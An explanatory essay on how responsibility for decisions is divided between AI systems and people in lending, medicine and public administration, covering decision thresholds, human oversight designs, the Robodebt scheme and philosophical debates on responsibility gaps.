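# Dividing responsibility between AI systems and people in regulated sectors

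## What does it mean to divide a decision between a machine and a person?

Banks, hospitals, airlines and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to score loan applicants, flag abnormal scans, predict equipment failures and sort benefit claims. An employee may read the system's output before deciding, or the output may take effect at once, with nobody looking at the case unless it goes wrong. Who should do which part of the work, and who answers for the result, matters most in regulated environments. In these fields, an organisation needs official permission to operate, must meet legal standards in how it treats people or controls hazards, and faces an authority that can inspect its work and punish failures. Examples include lending, medicine and aviation, but mostly not film recommendation.

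The European Union's AI Act defines the basic terms. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The organisation that develops such a system or puts it on the market is the provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital, is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit model and puts it into service under its own name is both. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) traces how Article 25 of the Act can move an organisation from one role to another, so that accountability moves with control of the system. The newest systems include AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions, such as making payments or bookings, by themselves.

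### The steps of a decision

A loan refusal involves at least seven steps, and software's role in them can vary widely.

| Step | In a loan decision | What a model contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The bank settles whether it wants profit alone or also wider access to credit | Nothing, in an ordinary scoring model; people set the measure it works to |
| Gathering facts | Income, debts, payment history | Can extract and compare data that people chose to collect |
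| Predicting | The chance that this applicant will default | Performs the step |
| Weighing outcomes | How bad a default is, compared with a wrong refusal | Can apply weights that someone supplies |
| Acting | Paying out or refusing | Can trigger the action, if the bank connects it |
| Explaining | Giving reasons to the applicant or the regulator | Can list factors or draft a text; the bank owes the explanation |
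| Correcting mistakes | Reopening a wrong refusal, repairing the model | Can flag unusual results; people must put them right |

Most such models make predictions. Engineers fit them to past cases so that their outputs score well on a chosen measure, such as prediction error. A lending model, for example, estimates how likely an applicant with a given income and given debts is to default. This estimate does not account for how much a wrong refusal matters.

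*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) builds an economic theory on the split between prediction and judgment, where judgment means working out the payoff of each action in each situation. In its example, a bank that knew whether a card payment was fraudulent would know whether to approve it. A bank that is unsure also needs to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or pay a thief. The same holds in radiology, where software might put the chance that a liver mass is malignant at 33.3%. Whether to intervene still depends on how harmful a needless biopsy would be compared with a missed cancer.

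Agrawal and his co-authors' model assumes that only people can do this second job. That assumption needs re-examining now that language models can read a description of costs and act on it.

### A loan at 12% risk

A hypothetical lending decision shows where the weighing enters. A lender gains G if a borrower repays a loan and loses L if the borrower defaults. It also counts H, the harm of refusing someone who would have repaid, such as a plumber who loses work because they cannot replace a van. A model predicts p, the risk of default.

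If the lender approves, its expected result is (1 − p)G − pL. If it refuses, the expected result is −(1 − p)H, because this harm arises only where the applicant would have repaid. Approving is the better choice when

(1 − p)G − pL > −(1 − p)H,

which rearranges to

p < (G + H) / (G + H + L).

If a lender gains 500 (G) when a loan is repaid and loses 5,000 (L) when the borrower defaults, the risk of default above which it refuses applicants depends on H, the harm it assigns to refusing someone who would have repaid. With H at zero, the cut-off is 500/5,500, or 9.1%. With H at 700, it is 1,200/6,200, or 19.4%. The lender would refuse an applicant with a 12% risk of default under the first policy and approve the same applicant under the second, using the same file and the same model. The loan would lose the lender 160 on average (0.88 × 500 − 0.12 × 5,000), while refusing it would cause an expected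 harm of 616 (0.88 × 700). The default data cannot show whether the lender should accept a loss of 160 to avoid 616 of harm, most of which falls on somebody else.

In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) derived the general rule for this cut-off from the costs of each kind of error and warned against double counting, which is an easy mistake to make with H. H should include only harm beyond the profit a lender loses by refusing a good customer, because the formula already counts that profit as G. Entering the lost 500 again as H would raise the cut-off to 16.7%, and the 12% applicant would get a loan because of an accounting error.

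Concern for the applicant can also be a reason to reject the loan, because a default can ruin the borrower as well as cost the bank money. If the lender keeps H at 700 but adds 5,000 to L for the borrower's own losses, the cut-off drops to 10.7% and the lender again rejects the applicant with a 12% chance of default.

When nobody chooses a cut-off, the software may apply a default. The programming library scikit-learn sorts cases into two classes at a probability of 50% unless someone changes the setting, according to its tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) treats that figure as a convention, well founded only if both kinds of error cause equal losses and the prediction model is correctly specified. In the lending example, using the 50% default amounts to setting H at 4,500,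 although nobody chose that value.

The same choice also arises outside banking. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the formula to donated kidneys, where a model estimates whether an organ should stay in the standard sequence of offers or leave it. The cut-off ranges from 10% to 91% across the study's cost ratios. *Man and machine* (2026) points out that in criminal courts, somebody has to decide whether a 35% risk of reoffending counts as high, and whether the cut-off should be lower for violent crimes.

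Software can calculate which action to take once it is told how bad each error would be, though not always reliably. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small language models on cases from 20 datasets, stating the severity of each error and asking for a probability and an action. When the models answered directly, without further training, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just given. Training corrected much of this. Afterward, three of the models misapplied the stated severities in fewer than 2% of cases when they also wrote out their reasoning and the problem came in a familiar form.

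The researchers also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, so that no action had a justification. Answering directly, the untrained models correctly identified whether a cost was missing, and which one, in only 11% to 43% of cases; after training, five of the six did so in at least 93%. These were small models that an organisation might run on its own hardware, and Yamin and his co-authors describe the largest models as already fairly coherent. However, the experiment tested how well models apply H, not how well they choose it, because a person had already written down the costs in every complete case.

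### What it means to own a decision

So someone must own H. "Own" covers several relations, and we can distinguish them using an ordinary hospital case from the Royal College of Nursing's *Accountability and delegation guide* for nursing staff in the United Kingdom.

On a night shift, one nurse took a break from 4 to 6 a.m. and left a colleague in charge of the patients. The colleague later said she had asked a support worker to do one patient's routine vital-sign checks. The support worker did not do them. The first nurse returned to find the patient unresponsive, and the patient died. The profession's regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, found that the colleague had done nothing to make sure the checks took place. It found that the first nurse had also failed to follow up delegated checks and had dishonestly recorded some that never happened. It struck both nurses off the register.

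The support worker received the task, which was the set of observations, and limited authority, since delegation in the RCN's sense transfers the authority to perform a specific task in a specified situation. The nurse in charge kept the responsibility, the duty that comes with a role, and still had to make sure that somebody checked the patient.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question the actor, pass judgement and expose the actor to consequences. Here the forum was the regulator's panel and the consequence was the loss of registration. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty, and it can fall on someone who was not on the ward. Wessex LMCs note in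 their guidance on delegation that employers accept vicarious liability for their staff, so a claim for compensation could be made against the hospital even if its managers had done nothing wrong that night.

If a monitoring system had the task and failed at it, the nurse would still have the same duty to confirm the result. Unlike the support worker, however, the system could not sit through an interview and admit the lapse. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction. In its framework, an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral duties or be liable. Handing a task to a machine therefore leaves fewer parties who can answer for it.

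### In the loop and on the loop

Regulators and companies usually describe the person's role in such arrangements as the "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to aviation, where a user must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. So two managers who both promise a human in the loop may have quite different jobs in mind.

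Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by whether the decision would happen without the person. A human in the loop must act before each decision takes effect, as when a loan officer has to sign every approval. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and can step in, as when loans go out automatically and a manager watching a screen can stop one. If the staff go home early, the first bank stops lending and the second carries on. An older scale of automation levels places "the computer acts if the human approves" next to "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time", but Baum and Laux treat them as different kinds of role for the person.

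The timing of oversight affects what a person on the loop can change. Someone who watches in real time can stop a particular loan. Someone who audits the week's decisions on Friday can improve next week's, but an applicant the system refused on Monday stays refused unless the bank reopens the case. In a third arrangement, the person sets limits in advance, such as a ceiling on what the system may pay out, and revises them with experience. Baum and Laux expect this arrangement to remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and in too many places for anyone to follow.

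Requiring a person to approve each decision is not automatically the safer design. An officer who clicks "approve" four hundred times a day may not be judging the cases at all, particularly given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Meaningful human involvement requires review by a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. A decision about a person or a hazard that takes effect without such review is an automated decision, even if an employee signed it, although courts and regulators apply their own tests.

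Practice seems to be moving from a human in the loop, who approves each decision, to a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that the first is today's default, and many expected a shift to the second as confidence grows. One, from the energy industry, spoke of a point at which "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". A defence project was the exception to this shift, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology can do.

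### The common rule

A common view is that the machine optimises patterns, while people own context, ethics and accountability. IQVIA, which sells technology to the health industry, writes in *The human edge of AI* (2025) that "the machine provides signals; humans provide judgment". UNC Executive Development's *Decision-Making Beyond AI* assigns low-risk, high-volume, pattern-based decisions to AI and keeps people central where context and ethical weight matter more. London Business School's *Good news for human beings AI doesn't do judgement* goes further, holding that a machine "does not exercise judgement" at all.

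Lawmakers have been writing something similar into rules. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) lists several examples from Asia, including proposed guidelines in Singapore that would hold boards and senior managers accountable for AI-assisted lending decisions, and a proposed right in Malaysia to review by a person with the authority and competence to overturn the machine's decision.

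The best-known statement of the rule is also one of the oldest, if it is genuine. *A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a page said to come from a 1979 internal IBM training course, though IBM's archivists could not find the original. According to the page, a computer "must never make a management decision" because it can never be held accountable.

That inference joins two claims that need separate tests. The first is that machines find patterns but cannot grasp context or weigh what matters ethically. This is an empirical claim, and better systems could make it false. The second concerns who may be held to account, which depends on law, institutions and moral argument, and a more accurate model does not by itself change it. Either claim could hold without the other. A system might one day choose H more wisely than a credit committee and still not be something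 a court could fine. A bank's board can already be held accountable for thousands of loans that no employee ever looked at.

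## What does a model that optimises patterns leave out?

The 12% risk in the lending example is an average over everyone whose file looks the same. Suppose half of those applicants have just accepted a better job and have a 4% risk of default, while the other half are about to lose their job and have a 20% risk. If the file has no field for either fact, even the best model gives them all 12%. A lender with a cut-off of 9.1% then refuses everybody, including the people with a 4% risk. Another million records of the same kind would make the 12% estimate more precise but would not separate the two groups, because someone has to ask applicants about their jobs to do that.

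A model can score well on its measure and still misjudge people. The simplest reason is that it lacks relevant facts. It may also have a poor target, its data may cover only some of the outcomes, conditions may have changed since it was trained, or a case may be unlike any in its records.

### A stand-in for the real goal

Engineers can fit a model only to something they can measure. A hospital's database records patients' bills but not how much care they need, so the engineers pick a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. Any gap between the proxy and the goal carries over into the model's output.

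In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found a gap between predicted cost and medical need in a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. The algorithm predicted what a patient would cost, and health systems spent less on Black patients because those patients had less access to care. For example, one of two equally ill patients might see specialists regularly and cost $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the second patient as much less in need.

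Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that tested only how well the algorithm forecast costs could have missed the problem.

The manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own data and worked with the researchers on a score that combined health with cost, which removed most of the measured disparity. The figures describe one product of the 2010s, but the repair is still instructive because the new score was also an ordinary prediction, only with a different target. A current language model might well identify cost as a poor proxy for illness if asked to review the original design, but somebody at the hospital would have to request that review and act on it.

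### Missing outcomes, new conditions and rare cases

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Imagine 1,000 applicants with irregular incomes. A loan officer approves the 200 who can show her healthy savings, and 10 of them, or 5%, default. She does not record the savings, so a model fitted to these loans will link irregular income with a 5% risk of default. If 160 of the other 800 would also have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 is 17%. A lender that replaced the officer with the model would approve a group whose default risk is far above its 9.1% cut-off. Tests on past loans would not reveal the error, because those loans went only to people the officer had picked.

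A lender's mistaken refusals are harder to detect than its mistaken approvals. An applicant who was refused a loan has no repayment record, so the data can't show that she would have repaid it. Similarly, hospitals get biopsy results only for the patients they biopsy. In *The limits of AI*, Bhardwaj warns of a feedback loop in lending and policing, where biased decisions become the data for later ones. A lender can break the loop by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This costs money, so someone has to decide whether the information is worth the cost.

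Conditions also change after training. A bank that used to lend to salaried branch customers might launch an app and attract delivery riders. Even the same kind of applicant can behave differently when interest rates change. For example, a household that could keep up its debt repayments at 2% interest may default at 6%. Monitoring can detect a new mix of applicants straight away, but a new default rate shows up only once loans have gone bad, which may take many months.

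Rare cases barely affect a model's score. If one applicant in 10,000 has a poor credit record because a fraudster borrowed in her name, a model that gets every such applicant wrong loses only a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy, even though each of them is wrongly denied a loan. If the bank lets a loan officer read the police report and act on it, the officer can see that the usual pattern does not apply and correct the mistake.

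### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a bad proxy can do serious damage even without machine learning. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and covered longer periods, usually a year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure. The software spread the income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. It then invited the person to explain any discrepancy. If the person did not, the department demanded repayment.

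A simplified benefit rule shows the error. Suppose the benefit is $550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, so it reaches zero at $1,200. A casual worker earns $2,400 in each of 13 fortnights, then has no work for the other 13 and claims the full benefit, $7,150 in all. She reports everything correctly and owes nothing. Her income for the year is $31,200, which averages $1,200 a fortnight. At that income she would be entitled to nothing, so the software treats the whole $7,150 as a debt. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, here $715.

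The benefit at her average income is $0, while the average of the benefits due at her actual incomes is $275. A University of Wollongong article explains this kind of mismatch through Jensen's inequality, a theorem about applying a curved or kinked formula to an average. Averaging works for someone with steady pay but fails for people with casual jobs and for students. An expert who reported to the later inquiry noted on Austaxpolicy that students' academic year does not line up with the tax year.

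Robodebt applied a simple rule, not machine learning. Bushell-Embling (2023), in *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, quotes the computer scientist Anton van den Hengel, who called it "ordinary human decision-making applied at scale". Robodebt therefore provides little evidence about the limits of AI, but it does test the other half of the common rule, that people will supply the context a machine lacks.

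The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with social security law. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by the campaign group Self Employed Australia, describes how the scheme lost the context that compliance officers had previously gathered by contacting recipients, examining their files and seeking information from employers. The scheme put the burden on recipients, who might have to prove what they had earned five years earlier. A whistle-blower said staff could not check the automated results against evidence that people had already sent in.

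The pilot had shown that, if its results held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would raise debts that were probably inaccurate. Managers, however, measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, which were also proxies and looked excellent.

Some officials also hid what they knew. The proposal that went to ministers for approval in 2015 did not mention averaging, whose legality government lawyers had already questioned. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal, and that in 2017 another had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal trial.

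The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The judgment also refers to many documented deaths connected to the debts. The government cancelled the debts and promised refunds, and a class action led to a first settlement of A$112 million in 2021. The Federal Court of Australia found little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew the scheme was unlawful, according to the summary of its ruling approving that settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

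The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved a further $475 million in compensation. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants and a total cost to the government of more than $2.4 billion. Many victims are still waiting for their money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments to people who chose an individual assessment are expected to start in mid-2028.

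The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear route for people to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and a body with power to audit them. These measures would help outsiders find a bad proxy even when the people running the system prefer not to look for one.

### Can machines now handle context?

A current language model can read a letter from an employer, which Robodebt's software could not do. It can identify that the job ended in March and generate a request for the last payslip. Facts that do not fit into a table can now inform the decision, so the claim that machines cannot grasp context needs new evidence.

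Evidence from medicine makes it difficult to maintain that software cannot gather and use the particulars of a case. In 2025, Nori and colleagues tested a system of several cooperating AI models on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and 21 physicians began with a short summary and had to ask for further findings, so the test covered choosing questions as well as answering them. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the system reached the right diagnosis in 80% to 85.5% of cases, against an average of 20% for the physicians. They also point out that the cases were unusually hard and that the physicians were generalists who could not use a search engine or consult colleagues. The result therefore does not establish that the system would beat a specialist team on an ordinary ward.

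Margondai and colleagues cite an OpenAI test of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared the results without knowing who had produced them, and rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks. Performance had roughly tripled from the 2024 models, and newer models have appeared since.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, while the judges did respond to sympathy. Attempts to prompt the model to decide more like the judges failed. Whether GPT-4o did worse than the judges depends on whether sympathy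 for a defendant should influence a judge's decision.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, asked Americans to rate ethical advice from GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column. Participants rated the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. This is evidence that a model can give moral reasons that people find good, but weaker evidence that the reasons are good, because there is no laboratory result to check the answer to a dilemma against, and fluent writing may raise the ratings. GPT-4o is also several generations old, so neither experiment shows the limit of what current models can do.

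### Different in kind, or short of information?

Bhardwaj holds that human judgement differs in kind from pattern finding. People can learn from sparse evidence, notice analogies and sense when a rule has stopped working. On this view, AI can mimic abduction, the forming of a plausible guess to explain a surprising fact, but cannot perform it. People do learn language from far less data. According to Margondai and colleagues, children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The same researchers cite a 2024 finding that models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. A model with such unreliable confidence will not reliably recognise the exceptional cases it should pass to someone else.

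The rival view is that the gap comes mostly from differences in access to information. A loan officer knows that the plumber needs a van because the plumber told her. Australia's compliance officers got context by opening files and asking employers, and a system with the same documents and permission to ask could do much of that work. The diagnostic experiment also fits this view, but there the doctors were the ones who lacked access, since they had to work without their usual sources of help. Even the overconfidence may come from training that rewards a confident guess over admitting ignorance, which engineers could change. The gap has also been narrowing. On GAIA, a set of questions that are simple for people but were hard for AI, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with added tools scored 15% in 2023. Later systems have scored substantially higher.

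A fair test would give a person and a machine the same file and the same chance to ask questions. Studies that come close to this, using cases that can be put into writing, support the access view. They provide less evidence about a patient who hesitates before answering or an applicant whose story changes between two meetings. Bhardwaj could reply that a machine's correct diagnosis is still only mimicry. That may be true, but the patient benefits equally either way, so it doesn't determine who should make the diagnosis.

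However, more information would not resolve the disagreement between GPT-4o and the judges. Both had the facts of the case but weighed them differently. The lender makes a similar judgement when it sets H, the harm of a wrong refusal. A model can propose a figure and give reasons for it, but a credit committee may understand those reasons and still reject the figure.

The common rule's claim about context therefore depends heavily on this dispute. If the access view is right, a bank that reserves all reading and questioning for its staff may be giving applicants a worse service, and the sensible division of work will change as systems improve. The claim about ethics depends on the dispute only in part, because better models may give better moral advice, but their skill does not give them the authority to choose whose losses count. The claim about accountability does not depend on it. Nobody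 supposed that Robodebt's averaging rule understood the people accused under it, yet the government had to repay them, and it would still have owed them that money if the software had understood them.

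## Why can an AI system not be held responsible?

After Robodebt, people who had paid false debts could sue the Australian government. Suing the software would have been pointless, because it owned nothing, could not give evidence and could not be deterred by a penalty. These obstacles roughly match the conditions philosophers and lawyers set for holding anyone responsible.

### The usual conditions

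*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional view that it is fair to hold someone responsible only if she controls what she does and what follows from it, knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. A responsible person should also be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked. Legal responsibility also requires a party that a court or regulator can punish or order to pay.

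A bank's refusal of a loan shows how differently the parties meet these conditions.

| Condition | The AI system | The loan officer | The bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Produces the score and may trigger the refusal, but did not choose the target or the cut-off | Has control only if she has the time and authority to overrule the score | Decides whether to buy, connect, limit or switch off the system |
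| Knowledge | Can use whatever is in the file | May know the applicant, but often not how the model reached its score | Can measure how often the model errs, but not foresee each error |
| Answering with reasons | Can generate reasons, which someone must check | Can explain her own part | Can explain why it uses the model and chose that cut-off |
| Sanction or compensation | Has no money or licence to lose | Can lose her job, but could seldom pay for large losses | Can pay, lose its licence or change its practice |

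AI systems could improve on the first three conditions, and language models have already made progress on the third. People don't meet the conditions perfectly either. *Find the Gap* points out that gaps in knowledge and control routinely arise among people, who still hold one another responsible. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends the minority view that some machines can deserve blame. It also notes that some writers in this debate are asking whether a machine can deserve punishment, while others are asking who owes an explanation.

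Greater accuracy does not help a model meet the last condition. An engineer can retrain a model after a bad refusal, which may prevent the next one, but retraining does not penalize the model or compensate the applicant.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator of a machine is responsible for what happens when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. If a man burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The operating manual, written or implied, describes what the machine will do and so transfers control to the user.

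This rule fails for a machine that learns during use, because nobody can write a complete manual for it. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower adapt to traffic. One day an executive waits half an hour for a lift on the 34th floor and misses a meeting at great cost. The operator gave no command that caused this. The manufacturer supplied a sound program, but the program had since changed its own settings by trial and error, a method that makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either of them. People cannot always check every output, because they often use such machines where no expert is available, as with a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. Society must therefore either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody meets the usual conditions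 for blame.

The argument is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. It is weaker for a credit model that engineers train, test and leave unchanged until the next version, although the bank may still be unable to explain individual scores. The argument also relies on a demanding idea of prediction. Suppose a hospital knows that its software misses three cancers in every 1,000 scans. It cannot predict which patients will be affected, but it can foresee that some will be, and it can pay for a second reading or set money aside for compensation. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. But we rarely demand a guarantee before holding someone responsible for a risky activity. Matthias himself accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without adequate warnings.

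Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, quotes his view that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. Sparrow wrote that to kill without such responsibility is to "treat our enemy like vermin". In 2016 John Danaher identified a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to see someone punished but no one deserves it. People may then find a scapegoat or lose trust in the law.

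### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. In this one, which they call the culpability gap, harm occurs that someone should have prevented, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.

The moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their actions to each other. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient why she reached her diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody is to blame. The public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the state. Case officers used to exercise discretion in person, but programmers and data analysts now make many of the important choices, often at private companies that may refuse to disclose how their systems work. The active responsibility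 gap arises when engineers and managers do not realise they have a duty to prevent future harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it.

All of these gaps can arise in systems that don't learn. Robodebt applied a fixed rule, yet recipients struggled to get an explanation of their debts, and managers who counted completed reviews had little reason to look for errors in them. People could still be blamed, since investigators found that two officials had intentionally misled others.

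Closing one responsibility gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund could pay a patient whose cancer the software missed without anybody explaining the mistake to her. A more transparent model might help her doctor explain it, but might not make anyone compensate her. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that a technical or legal fix could solve the whole problem by itself "solutionism".

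### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument. Either we can trace the harm to a responsible person, and there is no gap, or neither the machine nor anyone else is a suitable target for blame, and the demand for a culprit was mistaken. This is a good reply to someone who insists that every accident must have a culprit, but it is less helpful to an injured patient who, even if nobody deserves blame, may reasonably want an explanation, treatment and a promise that the hospital will change its procedures.

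Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may exist but argues that those who claim they do have not shown when they occur. In his example, an engineer deploys an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted exactly what it would do, but she is still to blame because she should have tried to identify and reduce the danger. An engineer who acted recklessly or maliciously would be even easier to blame. A gap could therefore open only where everyone took proper care. If so, careless people cannot use gaps to escape responsibility, which was one of the main worries about them.

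He also replies to Sparrow that an army obeys or breaks the rule against targeting civilians whether or not anyone can be blamed for a particular death. He adds that respect for the dead can take other forms, and that the most powerful way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons.

The weak point in Königs's argument is its reliance on "proper care". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem against Simpson and Müller, who compare AI failures to the collapse of a well-built bridge. We can accept that nobody is to blame for such a collapse because we know what careful bridge-building involves, but it is disputed whether we can set similar standards for AI. Königs also imagines a single engineer doing everything for his vehicle, deliberately setting aside what philosophers call the problem of many hands. A hospital's diagnostic software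 may combine one company's model, other hospitals' data and a local IT department's settings, and each contributor may have acted reasonably. Königs's argument will become more persuasive as regulators define what each contributor must do.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, objects that a responsibility gap cannot be a matter of indifference, because the term already implies that something is wrong. This dispute is largely about words, since Königs had noted that if a gap means a case where someone ought to be responsible, his position becomes that there are no gaps.

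According to Königs, Johannes Himmelreich, another sceptic, defined a gap as existing only when nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would be. This usefully excludes accidents that we would also forgive in people. But as Königs points out, whether there is a gap then depends on which person we imagine. A loan officer who refused the plumber would be to blame if she had ignored a payslip on her desk, but not if she had the same file as the model and followed a reasonable policy.

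Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that too many people are responsible, rather than too few. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. Kiener holds that the driver owes the parents an answer because he caused the death and, like everyone who drives, had a duty to guard against accidents. His answer may be only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. He may deserve no punishment, but it would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. If an autonomous lorry killed the child, its software engineers, testers and users might all owe such answers.

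Other philosophers reject this kind of responsibility without fault, arguing that the accident does not reflect the driver's judgement. Still, Kiener's account resembles how regulators work, since they can demand an explanation before they know whether anyone did wrong. In practice, though, the account makes so many people answerable that each can send the victim to the next.

Danaher now welcomes some responsibility gaps. A doctor who can save either an 80-year-old or a 50-year-old will feel she has done wrong whichever she chooses. Letting a machine choose could spare her that burden. However, somebody must still decide what the machine should count in each patient's favour, just as somebody must set H for a lender. The hospital would then be making the doctor's choice in advance for every patient.

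### Meaningful human control

If responsibility requires control, one response to the gap is to design systems so that people keep enough control to be held responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an influential account of "meaningful human control" in 2018, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use to address all four gaps.

In engineering, a person controls a machine when her actions reliably cause its behaviour. A loan officer who must click "approve" has this kind of control over every loan, even if she never opens a file. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two other conditions for control, which apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules.

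The first, tracking, requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The software doesn't have to understand those reasons, because people in the arrangement can act on them. When a bank's policy is to disregard debts that a fraudster ran up in a customer's name, the arrangement tracks that reason only if a police report of the fraud can change the outcome.

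The second, tracing, requires that for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system knows enough about what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may justly hold her to account for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role.

Tracing answers part of Matthias's argument. If a manager puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough, others can blame her for that decision. She did not foresee the particular crash, but she knew she could not rule one out.

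Tracking is harder to apply because its definition does not specify whose reasons count. Robodebt responded very well to the government's wish to save money but badly to social security law, so whether it tracked the relevant reasons depends on that choice. A powerful organisation may prefer to count only its own reasons.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with readable signs might be under meaningful human control without anyone supervising it. Conversely, an employee can sit at the controls without the knowledge or time to use them. She may then become a "moral crumple zone", someone who is blamed for a failure she could not have prevented.

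### Companies are not human either

Courts fine companies and order them to pay compensation, even though a company has no feelings and cannot go to prison. Liability is therefore not limited to human beings. Legislatures grant legal personhood for practical purposes, and if they can grant it to a bank, they could presumably grant it to the bank's software. Christian List has proposed treating some AI systems like group agents, such as organisations, and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* notes that this would also remove the responsibility gap.

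In a 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The aim was to compensate people even where no human was clearly at fault. In 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

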